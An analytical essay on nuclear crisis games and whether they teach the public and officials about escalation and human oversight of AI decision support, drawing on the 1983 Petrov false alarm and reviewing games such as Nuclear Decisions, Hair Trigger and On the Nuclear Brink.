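# Nuclear crisis games and public understanding of escalation and human oversight of AI

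## What crisis games are and what they are supposed to teach

In a nuclear crisis game, players act as leaders, officers or advisers during a simulated confrontation between nuclear-armed states. Militaries and analysts have long played such games, and designers now also make them for the general public. Some recent games add an AI system that assesses threats or recommends a response. Their designers hope players will better understand how crises escalate and why a person in command may trust a machine too much or too little. A 1983 false alarm in the Soviet Union involved most of the elements such a game has to represent.

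### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow. The centre ran Oko, the satellite part of the Soviet early-warning system, which used satellites, radars and software to detect and report possible missile attacks. Oko had formally entered service only the previous December. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and changed the alert from "launch" to "missile strike". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a survey by a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reports that the crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction.

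Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, which might leave the leadership 15 minutes to decide. The satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). No rule fixed how long the duty officer, Petrov, could take, but every minute he spent left less time for others.

Petrov doubted the computer's warning for reasons it had not taken into account. He expected an American attack to be massive and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. The satellite picture showed no launch. Radar operators had detected nothing, though radar would have picked up real missiles only later. The computer announced a target only after it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and Petrov was bothered that this one had passed so cleanly. He also knew the system well. According to Russia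 Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his working time tuning Oko's software, which the military had put into service before it was fully ready.

Petrov was still uncertain. In an Associated Press interview that appeared in The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*, he put his confidence at 50-50 and said he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He reported a false alarm and waited. After 23 minutes, no missiles had landed. According to Forden and colleagues, sunlight most likely caused the alarm. The satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana had lined up near the autumn equinox, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

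Podvig disputes most of the popular story that Petrov averted a nuclear war by keeping the warning to himself. In his reconstruction, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Alarms reached that level with some regularity, and the officers there would probably have recognised this one as false without him. Even if they had believed it, they and the political leadership would at most have sent a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Under Soviet procedure, they would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents on these incidents exist, but his account fits what he can establish about Soviet procedure better than the popular story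 does. In his account, Petrov's judgment was still sound, but it had smaller consequences. A game in which the world ends whenever the player in Petrov's role confirms the alarm would be exciting but would teach players inaccurate history.

### Machine advice and human control in late 2026

Oko was an early decision-support system, meaning software that gives assessments, forecasts or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Petrov's story often comes up in discussions of keeping a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a machine cannot act until a person approves. In 1983, a launch needed approval from the country's leaders, who ranked far above Petrov, but the alarm could pass up the chain of command without anyone's approval.

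Most military AI today is decision support, as Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* A person can accept, revise or reject a decision-support system's output. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, contrast these systems with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. They note that states have not ruled out using AI to identify nuclear launches, spot preparations for one, or help select a response. Early warning in the United States is already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a modernisation of American nuclear command that makes the question of whether to add AI more pressing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews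 Are Critical*, published in September 2026, that this integration is underway and that the safety frameworks for it do not exist.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt the usual argument for AI in early warning, that faster processing gives leaders more time. A missile takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. A system that is highly accurate in tests can still produce a rare false detection, so somebody has to verify each alarm. Machine-learning systems are opaque, which slows this check and may use up the time that the software saves.

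Amoroso and colleagues write that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. A senior Trump administration official told Politico, as Futurism reported, that the administration also supports human control over nuclear weapons. In the same report, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

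These are statements of policy, and nuclear arms control treaties are in poor shape. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House still sees modest progress on issues that involve both AI and nuclear risk, and thinks agreement may come more easily there than elsewhere in arms control.

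A promise about the launch decision does not cover the information that reaches the person deciding. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October essay by Slovic and Lin (2026) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, addresses this gap. They argue that an AI system could help start a nuclear war without launching a weapon or even recommending a strike, because it can flood leaders with warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can digest them and so aggravate ordinary weaknesses of judgment. To show those weaknesses, they cite a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike would end sooner. Support for a strike was 31.6 percent among people told that it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 percent among those told 2 million. When people were shown both options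 together, only 5.1 percent chose the larger strike, but support for some nuclear option rose to 40 percent. The casualty figures were explicit throughout, so more accurate information would not have solved the problem. The experiment did not involve AI, so the claim that AI makes such distortions worse is Slovic and Lin's inference.

An incident from the spring of 2026 gives the worry some substance. Lillis and Cohen's CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), said that American forces, then at war with Iran, had acted on intelligence that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They prepared to intercept the ship, but called the operation off when officials worked out that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo for the analyst who used it, according to an agency summary in The Straits Times,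 *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story relies on four anonymous sources. If it is right, people were in charge at every step, because an analyst passed the error on and other officials caught it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues against the fear of machines starting a war, yet its title also fits this case, in which people prepared to intercept a ship because of a chatbot's error.

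### Ways to escalate and ways to misjudge a machine

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can be deliberate, as when India struck deep inside Pakistan during their short conflict of May 2025. It is inadvertent when an intended act crosses a line that the other side cares about. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship to stop its cargo, Beijing might have seen an attack. Accidental escalation starts from an error or malfunction. Podvig recounts that in the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed the order, while the rest recognised the mistake.

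People can misjudge machine advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft although human operators were in the loop, and Amoroso and colleagues treat friendly-fire incidents of this type as anecdotal evidence of the bias. Experiments in aviation and simulated military decisions provide a separate, larger body of evidence. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, an officer who has experienced two false alarms might dismiss the next alarm even though engineers have since repaired the system.

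Calibrated trust lies between them and means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. This is harder than it sounds, because how likely an alarm is to be real depends on the situation as well as on the system. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a surprise attack on a quiet night is one in a million, and that the system catches every real attack but raises a false alarm one night in a thousand. An alarm is then about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that night to one in a hundred and the system's error rate stays the same, an alarm is about ten times more likely to be real than false.

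Petrov reasoned roughly along the first of these lines when he judged an attack out of the blue improbable. The second helps explain why Podvig considers false alarms much more dangerous during a crisis. It also means that nobody can judge from one good outcome whether a decision-maker's trust was well calibrated. Soviet operators widely and rightly regarded their warning systems as unreliable. The same scepticism toward a far better system in the middle of a war could be algorithm aversion.

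### Four kinds of game and four uses

A serious game is designed mainly to teach, train, persuade or gather data, though it may also entertain. The term covers everything from a browser game about a missile alert to a week-long exercise for generals. A wargame is a narrower category in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences, usually over several turns, so a threat in one round may lead to a mobilisation in the next. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reads out developments and participants say how they would respond. The main product is their discussion, and the scenario may follow a fixed course whatever they decide. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has used a tabletop exercise to examine how AI in nuclear command might affect stability between nuclear powers.

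Experimental wargames are the most recent of these methods to attract attention. Researchers run the same game many times and vary one feature, such as whether players have an AI adviser, to measure its effect on play. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for applying the method to AI and nuclear risk. Proud Prophet, a traditional wargame held in the United States in 1983, ended in simulated nuclear war. Such a game may shock its participants, but a single run cannot show what caused the ending. Simpler rules allow dozens or hundreds more runs, though Rautenbach acknowledges that simplification can also remove the confusion that made a wargame worth playing.

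What counts as success depends on the purpose:

| Use of the game | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Informing the public | Players understand the subject better afterwards |
| Training officials | Players do their own jobs better in a later crisis |
| Gathering data | Players' choices reveal something about real decisions |
| Advocacy | Players leave more inclined to support a policy |

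One game can serve two of these purposes, and its makers often want it to, but the purposes also interfere with each other. A campaigner might build a game in which every choice except disarmament ends in catastrophe. That game could persuade players very well, but researchers would learn almost nothing from their choices about how leaders behave, because the designer fixed the outcome in advance. This makes the debriefing important. In this guided discussion after the game, players compare the game with reality and say what they learned, so it is the obvious place to point out that a result came from the rules rather than the world.

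### The claim in five premises

Advocates of crisis games usually claim that playing them helps people understand escalation and the human oversight of machines. That claim rests on at least five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. **The game represents escalation and machine advice well enough.** Players can only learn what the rules contain. If the simulated adviser is wrong half the time, they will learn to ignore it, which is poor preparation for a system that is wrong once in ten thousand cases. The list of available actions matters too. In the survey that Slovic and Lin describe, putting a smaller nuclear strike beside a larger one made nuclear use more popular overall, and every game designer writes such a list.

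2. **People play enough as they would act.** Rautenbach cites scholars who find that behaviour in wargames resembles that of real decision-makers more closely than survey answers do, because players compete and live with their choices. That is a comparison with surveys, a fairly low bar. Nobody dies in a game, the players know it, and a student playing a president has neither a president's experience nor a president's advisers.

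3. **Play teaches more than reading or watching.** The Petrov case fits on a page. A game about it might take an hour, and an exercise for officials may take days of scarce time. Players who know more after a game than before it have shown that they learned something, which a good article or film might have taught them faster. Only a comparison with those alternatives bears on this premise.

4. **The learning lasts and transfers.** Transfer is the use of what someone learned in a game in a different situation. A player may become skilled at beating one scenario, or feel strongly about nuclear war for an evening, and be no better a month later at questioning a confident machine about something else.

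5. **The game reaches people for whom it matters.** Who these are depends on the use. For public education they are citizens who do not already follow nuclear policy, and who are perhaps the least likely to download a game about it. For oversight of nuclear weapons they are a small number of officers, advisers and heads of government, whose diaries are full and who may send a deputy.

Some uses of crisis games depend on more of these premises than others. A research game needs only the first two, because it studies the players' choices and doesn't have to teach anyone. A game for the public can still work despite some unrealistic play if the debriefing is good, but it has little to offer if an article would teach the same lessons as well. Training for officials needs all five, and its real test would be how they act in a nuclear crisis.

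## How games for the public represent nuclear escalation

In a game, players can escalate a crisis only in the ways the designer has provided. The designer decides which actions exist and what players give up to take them, how much players can see, how the opponent reacts, how fast time passes and what counts as winning. Together, these decisions form a theory of how escalation works, even if nobody writes it down. If that theory is poor, the game does not meet the first premise, that it represents escalation and machine advice well enough for players to learn from it.

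### Rules as a theory of escalation

*Global Thermonuclear War 3*, by the pseudonymous developer stylishjedi, describes the rules of a free browser game of the same name. Countries can take only economic and political actions in the first turn, but they can launch air strikes from the second and use troops from the third. Every country's uranium enrichment rises by 7 percent a turn until it reaches 100 percent, and the first nuclear weapon appears around turn 12. A country is eliminated when its population falls below 500,000, and the last one left wins.

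In the game, every state is on its way to acquiring nuclear weapons, countries gain the means of war over time regardless of what their rivals do, and two surviving countries cannot both win by making peace. These rules would be strange as claims about the world. The developer calls the game satire and "not a manual", which is reasonable, and nobody is likely to train officers with it. Designers of serious games have to settle the same questions, but their choices are harder to notice because they look sensible.

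A designer who wants players to experience inadvertent escalation has to hide the opponent's limits, because players who can see a limit can't cross it by mistake. The game also has to reveal them afterwards, or players will think the opponent reacted at random. Accidental escalation is easiest to represent as a random event, but a player who loses to one learns that accidents happen and not much about how someone might have caught the error.

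Scoring can make nuclear war attractive without the designer intending it. Suppose a player gets one point for winning and nothing for either losing or mutual destruction. A player who is about to lose, and who thinks a nuclear strike has a one-in-ten chance of winning and will otherwise end in mutual destruction, should launch, because the strike is worth 0.1 points on average and restraint is worth zero. If mutual destruction scores minus 100 instead, the same strike is worth about minus 90. Someone watching the first version might conclude that people are reckless with nuclear weapons, when the players were responding sensibly to the scoring.

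Four games from universities, think tanks and campaigning organisations give players quite different roles and goals.

| Game | Player's role | Pace | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Decisions | Various officials and citizens | Five minutes in a crisis, with years of policy decisions around it | Find out how policy choices make a crisis more or less dangerous |
| Hair Trigger | President of the United States | Turns, about ten minutes a game | Take 1,700 weapons off high alert |
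| Nuclear Negotiator | Chief negotiator of a nuclear-armed state | 24 hours of talks, with timed choices | Get the strongest treaty before the deadline |
| On the Nuclear Brink | Senior director on the White House's National Security Council | Three turns | Protect American interests while managing escalation |

### Nuclear Decisions and the years before an alarm

*Nuclear Decisions* opens with a report that the United States might be under nuclear attack. The player has five minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), part of the University of Maryland, made the game with the design company Playmatics, Public Radio International and N Square, and wrote its episodes between May 2018 and September 2019. The interface, still visible in PRI's *Nuclear Decisions*, has a clock set to 5:00, a list of sources, a file that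 stays empty until the player clicks on a source, and a reminder to review the information before deciding.

After the alarm, the player makes a series of policy decisions spread over several years, with factual material and advisers who disagree. According to PRI's introduction, another crisis then arrives that reflects those choices. Nancy Gallagher, CISSM's director and the game's creator, described the design in *Nuclear Decisions*, a CISSM interview that compares the game with Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*. She compares the structure to a choose-your-own-adventure book in which several variables go up or down depending on what the player does. Presidents make only some of the decisions. Members of Congress, diplomats, intelligence and military officials, and people in advocacy organisations make others, because Gallagher wants players to see that all of them shape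 the conditions in which a president eventually has to act.

One chain of choices in CISSM's *Nuclear Decisions* concerns relations with Russia. Players decide whether American officials should reopen diplomatic channels with their Russian counterparts, which the game's welcome page gives as an example of a seemingly small decision with large effects. When Gallagher wrote the episodes, the background dispute was over Crimea. By Gallagher's account, such choices determine whether relations improve or deteriorate, which then affects what information is available in later scenarios, how people interpret ambiguous reports and which options exist. The final decision still matters, but earlier ones make it easier or harder to get right. If the final crisis brings another apparent launch, a player who left the channels closed has less help in working out what Moscow is doing and more reason to fear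 the worst. Reopening them would have given the player better information and perhaps options besides guessing.

A hypothetical example, with figures that don't come from the game, shows why the channel could matter so much. Suppose again that an alarm is about ten times more likely to be real than false. A Russian officer then denies that anyone has launched, and the Americans know this officer well enough to think such a denial is twenty times more likely if no attack is underway than if one is. The alarm is now about twice as likely to be false as real. The same denial from a stranger would be almost no evidence, because an attacker would also deny launching. A channel that officials first open during the crisis may therefore help much less than one they have used for years.

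The replay rule reinforces this sense of consequence. If a player returns to an old module and gets a different result, the player must either keep the old decision or accept the new one and replay every later module in the changed context. Gallagher has students play several times, including once as a hawk and once as a dove, and compare how events unfold. The comparison makes for a good discussion, but it can't isolate the effect of any one decision because a hawk and a dove differ on nearly all of them. A student who changes only the decision about Russia would learn more about that decision. Even then, the result reflects what CISSM believes about diplomacy, since CISSM wrote the consequences.

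Nuclear Decisions therefore shows how accidental and inadvertent escalation can combine: a doubtful warning becomes more dangerous because of a long exchange of moves that each side may have thought reasonable. It gives less room to the middle of a crisis, when rivals mobilise, threaten and strike over days or weeks. Its treatment of machine advice is the closest of the four to what happened at Serpukhov-15, because the player can check an apparent launch against other sources and disbelieve it. But calibrated trust requires knowing how often a system is wrong, which the player can't learn from checking one alarm.

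### Hair Trigger and the risk of accidents

*Hair Trigger* represents the danger of accidents as a number that rises and falls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) developed the mobile game with money from the MacArthur Foundation (*Game Shares Complexity of Nuclear Power*, July 2020). According to the app's store page (Simcoach Games, *Hair Trigger*, 2020), the player is a newly elected president who has to take 1,700 American and Russian weapons off hair-trigger alert, a state of readiness in which crews can launch almost at once.

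NTI's *New Mobile Game Challenges Players to Take Nuclear Weapons Off of Hair-Trigger* explains that the player, as president, spends points of political capital on negotiated deals with Russia or on unilateral cuts in alert levels. It describes advisers whose advice sometimes conflicts and a Russian ambassador who plays a "frenemy". Between turns, random events change the player's political capital, public opinion and the risk of an incident. Many of these events come from history, including the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii. Benjamin Reichard, then a public policy student at the University of Maryland, reviewed the game in *Hair Trigger Game Brings Nuclear Risks to Life*, which NTI published on its own site. He wrote that the random events taught him several pieces of history and made the danger feel more real.

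These rules are based on the theory that risk builds up while weapons remain on alert, until an accident causes a catastrophe. The theory is respectable, and NTI also campaigns on it. By making removal from alert the goal, NTI treats a disputed question as settled. Strategists disagree about whether two states that had taken their missiles off alert might race to put them back on alert during a crisis, making the crisis worse.

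Most escalation in the game is accidental, and deliberate escalation mostly happens elsewhere in the world. Reichard lost one game when India attacked Pakistan after several random events had raised the risk of an incident. He concluded, correctly, that the danger is global. But as he describes it, the attack followed from a high risk level, so a player would learn little about why an Indian government might order one. The player, as president, makes choices about arms control and domestic politics, and has little chance to start a war by misreading Russia. The president's advisers are human. False alarms are events for the president to manage, and NTI describes no way for the player to examine the system behind an alarm.

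### Bargaining and advising

Chatham House, a British think tank, made Nuclear Negotiator with the design studio Jollywise. The game is about preventing crises by treaty, so it contains the least escalation of the four. BIMA's *Nuclear Negotiator Game* (2024), an award entry from the British Interactive Media Association, describes a series of timed scenarios in which intelligence, disinformation, the media and past experience influence the negotiator's choices. A negotiator who believes a planted story might harden their position without good reason, and the other side would then react, which is a mild form of inadvertent escalation.

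Chatham House (2022) had already studied how information and intuition come into play in nuclear decisions. Its prize announcement, *International Security Programme wins prize for innovative nuclear negotiations game* (2024), says that the game repackages years of research on arms control decisions. BIMA's entry says the game realistically simulates negotiators' work because it rests on empirical data, but good research behind the scenarios does not guarantee realism. Real negotiators answer to a government and will face the same counterparts next year, and 24 simulated hours leave little time for either to matter. The game also leaves out missile alerts and military moves. Players get useful practice in doubting what they read, but the doubtful material reaches them through intelligence and the media, and they have no decision-support system whose reliability they could judge.

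*On the Nuclear Brink*, a game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, contains the most escalation. In each of three turns, the player reads intelligence and news and then recommends one of three policies to the president. One scenario, set in 2024, starts with a crisis in Lithuania that grows into a confrontation between the United States and Russia. In the other, set in 2028, Chinese and Taiwanese naval vessels come too close in the Taiwan Strait, and a series of political and military moves follows. In both, the player must try to defend allies or interests firmly enough to deter an opponent without provoking a larger war.

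The CSIS game covers deliberate escalation and, especially in the Taiwan scenario, inadvertent escalation. CSIS mentions no technical malfunction or false warning. Players choose from three options in each of three turns, which allows at most 27 sequences of choices, and they cannot choose a response that isn't listed. CSIS concedes that the choices are "by no means comprehensive" and says they are meant to start a discussion of benefits and risks. That is a good reason for limiting the choices if a discussion takes place, but someone playing alone might conclude that each stage of a crisis has three solutions. The player acts as an adviser and has no AI adviser to question, although having to give advice based on imperfect information may show how easily a clear recommendation can hide doubt.

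### The missing AI adviser

None of these four games gives the player an AI adviser to supervise, and as of late 2026 no other substantial public nuclear game appears to do so. This is a large gap if games are to teach the public about human oversight of AI, because players get no practice in questioning an AI's advice.

Such games do exist for professionals. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming in War Games* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, describes Snow Globe, a system in which people play open-ended war games alongside or against characters run by large language models. The first jointly designed game took place in April 2025. It is meant to test how people and AI can work together in intelligence analysis. Rautenbach also wants games with AI decision support, but as research tools that produce evidence for policymakers.

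The nearest thing for the public is a classroom exercise without AI. In The Officer's Dilemma, from the Carnegie Council (2026), an American organisation for ethics in international affairs, students consider a duty officer whose early-warning system has reported a missile. The radar data is uncertain, communications are silent and the officer has 10 to 15 minutes. Five groups discuss what the officer should do, the class votes, and the teacher then reveals that the scenario is based on Stanislav Petrov's experience in 1983. For homework, students consider whether the outcome would be the same today, with AI and cyberattacks. Students decide only once whether to trust the warning system, and they have no record of its past performance.

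Adding an AI adviser to a short game would be easier than making it instructive. If the adviser were wrong 5 percent of the time, about 86 percent of players would see no mistakes in a game with three decisions, and about 36 percent would see none in a game with 20. Most players of the short game would conclude that the adviser was reliable, which is roughly right but would not prepare them for its failures. Raising the error rate to 50 percent would show nearly all players a failure, but they would learn to ignore the adviser. A better design might keep errors rare, tell players the system's record and let them spend some of their limited time checking its advice.

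A game should give players little time to check AI recommendations, because people in real operations can have little time too. Rautenbach cites reports that people took as little as 20 seconds to verify a target listed by Lavender, an AI system that generated target lists for Israeli forces in Gaza. The accounts come from six unnamed intelligence officers and remain largely unverified. If they are accurate, the person approving a target had barely enough time to read the recommendation. A game could put players under similar time pressure and then show them which recommendations were wrong.

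### False alarms as an easy way out

Gallagher complains that many treatments of nuclear crises use the false alarm as an "easy way out". This is a problem in a game because players quickly learn the pattern. If every alarm is false, a player can always be right by disbelieving every alarm, without looking at the evidence. That looks like wise scepticism, but it would be algorithm aversion if the warning system were usually right.

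*A House of Dynamite* avoids this escape. Its characters have about eighteen minutes while a missile flies toward Chicago. They learn that the missile is real, but not who launched it or why. Missile defence offers a possible way out, but the film stresses how unreliable it is. Samuel Hickey, who interviewed Gallagher, thinks the film skips the political, technological and doctrinal decisions that make such a crisis possible. Gallagher criticises it for concentrating on one American decision, with little reasoning about how other countries would respond, and points out that a robust channel to Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang would have made it a very different story.

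The same complaint could apply to Nuclear Decisions, which also opens with an alarm that may be false. Gallagher answers that the deeper uncertainty in the game is political. Players have to judge the other side's motives as well as the warning, and their earlier decisions affect both judgments. This defence is reasonable, and the second crisis strengthens it because players can't treat the opening alarm as an isolated puzzle. It still matters how often the alarms in the game are real. To keep players from guessing, a designer could vary whether the alarm is real from one play to the next.

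The Carnegie Council's exercise is more open to the objection because its main reveal is that the officer who doubted the alarm was right. It also gets the history wrong. In the classroom scenario, a report triggers automatic retaliation, and the teacher tells students that Petrov "chose not to report". Petrov did report the alert, with his assessment that it was false, and in Podvig's reconstruction no launch would have followed automatically. Students can vote only to report immediately or not to report, so they cannot choose to report the alert as false, as Petrov did.

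Because the exercise offers only two choices, it presents human oversight as one brave person defying a machine and breaking the rules. If it included the missing choice, oversight would mean telling superiors what the machine has detected and how far to trust it, a skill that far more people could use. A teacher could bring the lesson closer to the real problem by starting with one of the homework questions, which asks how the fictional country could redesign its procedures to leave more room for discussion and for weighing options.

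### An economy that a player can beat

Hair Trigger lets players use political capital to gain more of it, a flaw familiar to people who play strategy games. Reichard found that after a few turns he could "go infinite" and reach the maximum. He then used it to raise public support and reduce the number of weapons with little difficulty, and he won most of his games. He noted that a real president can't keep gaining favour indefinitely by investing in the economy and signing popular laws.

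This happens whenever a resource produces more of itself and nothing slows it down. If every point invested returned 1.3 points a turn, ten points would become 37 after five turns. A scandal that removed five points would take half the player's total at the start, but only about a seventh after those five turns. The historical near misses would still appear on screen, but the player would have less and less reason to worry about the political damage from them.

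Reichard learned that Russia was more willing to negotiate than he had expected, and that eliminating the weapons could take over a decade. Russia's willingness may reflect the game's settings more than Russian policy. The timeline is odd, since a newly elected president can serve at most eight years, but it is probably still right to suggest that arms control moves slowly.

NTI's stated aim was to raise awareness, which is more modest than modeling the presidency accurately. Jessica Trybus of Simcoach Games, the developer, hoped players would learn more and get involved, and Reichard praised the link at the end to further information and ways to act. For these purposes, a simple economy is a minor fault. It is a bigger problem for the view of Ernest Moniz, NTI's co-chair, that the game can give younger generations a taste of how challenging their job of finding solutions to nuclear risks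 will be, because a player who has unlimited political capital after a few turns will find the job rather easy.

### Nuclear weapons as prizes

Commercial games reach more people and usually don't have to teach anything. *Playing doomsday* (Pantoliano, 2025) examines Call of Duty, a series of shooting games that has sold over 425 million copies. In its multiplayer mode, a nuclear weapon is typically the reward for killing 25 or 30 opponents in a row without dying. In eight of the 17 titles that Pantoliano tabulates, a player who sets off the top weapon, usually a nuclear one, wins the match immediately, regardless of the score.

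Pantoliano argues that such rules help to legitimise the possession of nuclear weapons. They link the bomb with skill and success and hide the dead behind a mushroom cloud and a victory screen. For escalation, the more basic omission is that nobody can retaliate, because the explosion ends the match. The weapon solves the player's problem completely, at a moment when a real crisis would become much worse. It is a rare prize, so these games don't quite make it an ordinary weapon, but they do make using it the obvious choice.

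Nuclear weapons play a different role in the same series' story missions. In *Call of Duty 4: Modern Warfare* (2007), a nuclear explosion kills the player's character along with many other soldiers. The player cannot win that scene, and nobody gains from the explosion. Game designers therefore don't have to treat nuclear weapons as prizes, although the need for a winner in competitive matches pushes them to.

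The evidence here concerns what the games depict. Pantoliano took notes on 100 hours of play streamed by two professional players, and says the article does not argue that games influence individuals' opinions. Elsewhere, though, Pantoliano maintains that repeated representations will affect how people think about nuclear weapons, which the study did not test. The article opens with a five-year-old who shouted during a game of tag that she had a nuke, and later explained that people with nukes win. The story suggests how a rule can carry over from one game to another, but the child may have learned a rule of tag without forming a view on nuclear policy.

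Developers mostly talk about difficulty and fun. In a blog post that Pantoliano quotes, the makers of Call of Duty: Warzone describe a mode that demands perfection from players. Blindflug Studios, the Swiss-Polish maker of the real-time nuclear war game First Strike, claims a more serious purpose. Its *Fact Sheet* says the studio wants to make fun games about real-world dilemmas and believes games can let players experience complex problems. Commercial interest in the subject continues. Kicevski (2026), in *War Thunder's Nuclear Escalation Simulator Test Runs Through Oct. 29*, reported that the online combat game War Thunder was testing a large-scale mode, Nuclear Escalation, with its simulator players.

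Theatre Europe, a 1985 commercial game for home computers, was meant to make the decision to use nuclear weapons less casual. Players had to telephone a real number for the launch code, as McNally (2026) recounts in *Theatre Europe made you phone for permission to start a nuclear war*. The call required effort that had nothing to do with points. It may also have made the weapon more tempting, since McNally begins by observing that people want to press a forbidden button. A designer could remove the call for half the players to test whether the delay makes anyone reconsider.

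### How many people play and what they learn

Hair Trigger is the only one of the four with useful public figures, and they are small. The *Hair Trigger* page on AppGoblin, a service that estimates app use, lists about 3,500 Android installations, roughly 71 monthly active users and an average of 3.4 stars from 39 ratings. Apple's store lists 40 ratings, with an average of 4.0. The number of iPhone downloads can't be reliably inferred from ratings, so the total is unknown, but nothing suggests a mass audience. Blindflug, the developer of First Strike, says that more than eleven million people have played its game. A developer's count of players isn't directly comparable with an outside estimate of installations, but the gap is so wide that better counting would hardly change the comparison.

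The other three games appear to have no published player totals. On the Nuclear Brink is available on request from CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues, so members of the public cannot play it without requesting it first. Descriptions of Nuclear Negotiator differ on its intended audience. BIMA's entry says that the game educates the policy community, whereas Games for Change's *Nuclear Negotiator* calls it an "interactive civic experience". Marion Messmer of Chatham House spoke of reaching new audiences with a think tank's work. It would help to know which group the designers had in mind, because a few hundred players could be an excellent result among arms control officials but a poor one among citizens.

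No evaluation of what players learned from any of the four games appears to have been published. Nuclear Negotiator won a bronze award for education from BIMA, and the Webby Awards' *Hair Trigger Game* page lists NTI's game as an honoree. Judges can recognise good design and a worthwhile subject, but they don't measure what players know afterwards. Reichard's review is useful because he says what he learned and how he beat the rules, but he is one student who was already interested in the subject.

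Researchers have paid more attention to other games. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, academics built SIGNAL to collect data on players' strategies, and a separate study used the commercial game DEFCON to look at learning. Games can also be used with people who already work on security policy. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes taking them a virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit. Even a small trial of the four games here would be an advance. Researchers could give one group Nuclear Decisions and another an article on the same policies, then ask both groups to judge an unfamiliar alarm a month later.

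## Crisis exercises for officials and experts

Officials and analysts were playing out nuclear crises decades before designers made such games for the public. The players include people who might one day advise a president or command a warning centre, and some exercises left records of what the players decided and how they felt about it. Calling such an exercise a success can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. A questionnaire on the day can show that players found it absorbing. Showing that it changed their minds requires a record of their views before the game and again some time after it. To show that it changed government policy, a historian needs documents that connect the decision with the game, and a reason to rule out other causes.

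### How an expert exercise runs

Many later exercises descend from a game that social scientists devised in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force funded. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), an archival history, reprints the game's rules. Teams represented governments. Other players represented "nature" and introduced events outside any government's control, such as a famine, a new technology or the death of an important person. Referees, now usually called the control team, ran the game.

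Each team submitted its moves in writing, with a date, and the referees could ask for its reasons and what it expected to happen. The team also named who should learn of the move, but the referees could overrule that choice and leak the whole move, part of it or a false version. They also ruled on whether the move was feasible, and the team could argue with the ruling. A government could not ignore its own laws or use a weapon it did not possess. Once the other teams had responded, the referees could let the crisis continue, or go back to an earlier date and try a different move. In the debriefing, the players discussed the moves and evaluated the strategies.

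In a hypothetical game, the American team moves bombers to a base in Turkey to reassure an ally, and tells only that ally. The referees let the Soviet team learn about the bombers but not the reason for them. If the Soviet team mobilises, the American players experience inadvertent escalation that nobody scripted. In the debriefing, both teams can compare their written moves and see where their expectations differed. The players wrote those expectations down before they knew the outcome, so hindsight can't alter the record.

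Free play also avoids the fixed list of options in a game like On the Nuclear Brink. But much of the theory of escalation then depends on the referees' judgment rather than printed rules, which makes it harder to inspect. Two control teams could disagree about whether a limited strike frightens a foreign public into demanding peace, and their players would then learn opposite lessons from the same move.

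### Two Cold War Games at RAND

The social scientists designed their game in reaction to one that RAND's mathematicians had built in 1954, also called the Cold War Game. In the mathematicians' game, players managed 19 countries between them. They used chips and pegs on a board to trade five commodities, form alliances and fight wars. Olaf Helmer, who helped to develop the game, wanted expert judgment to be used in writing the rules but not in playing, when a person would act as "something like an analogue computer".

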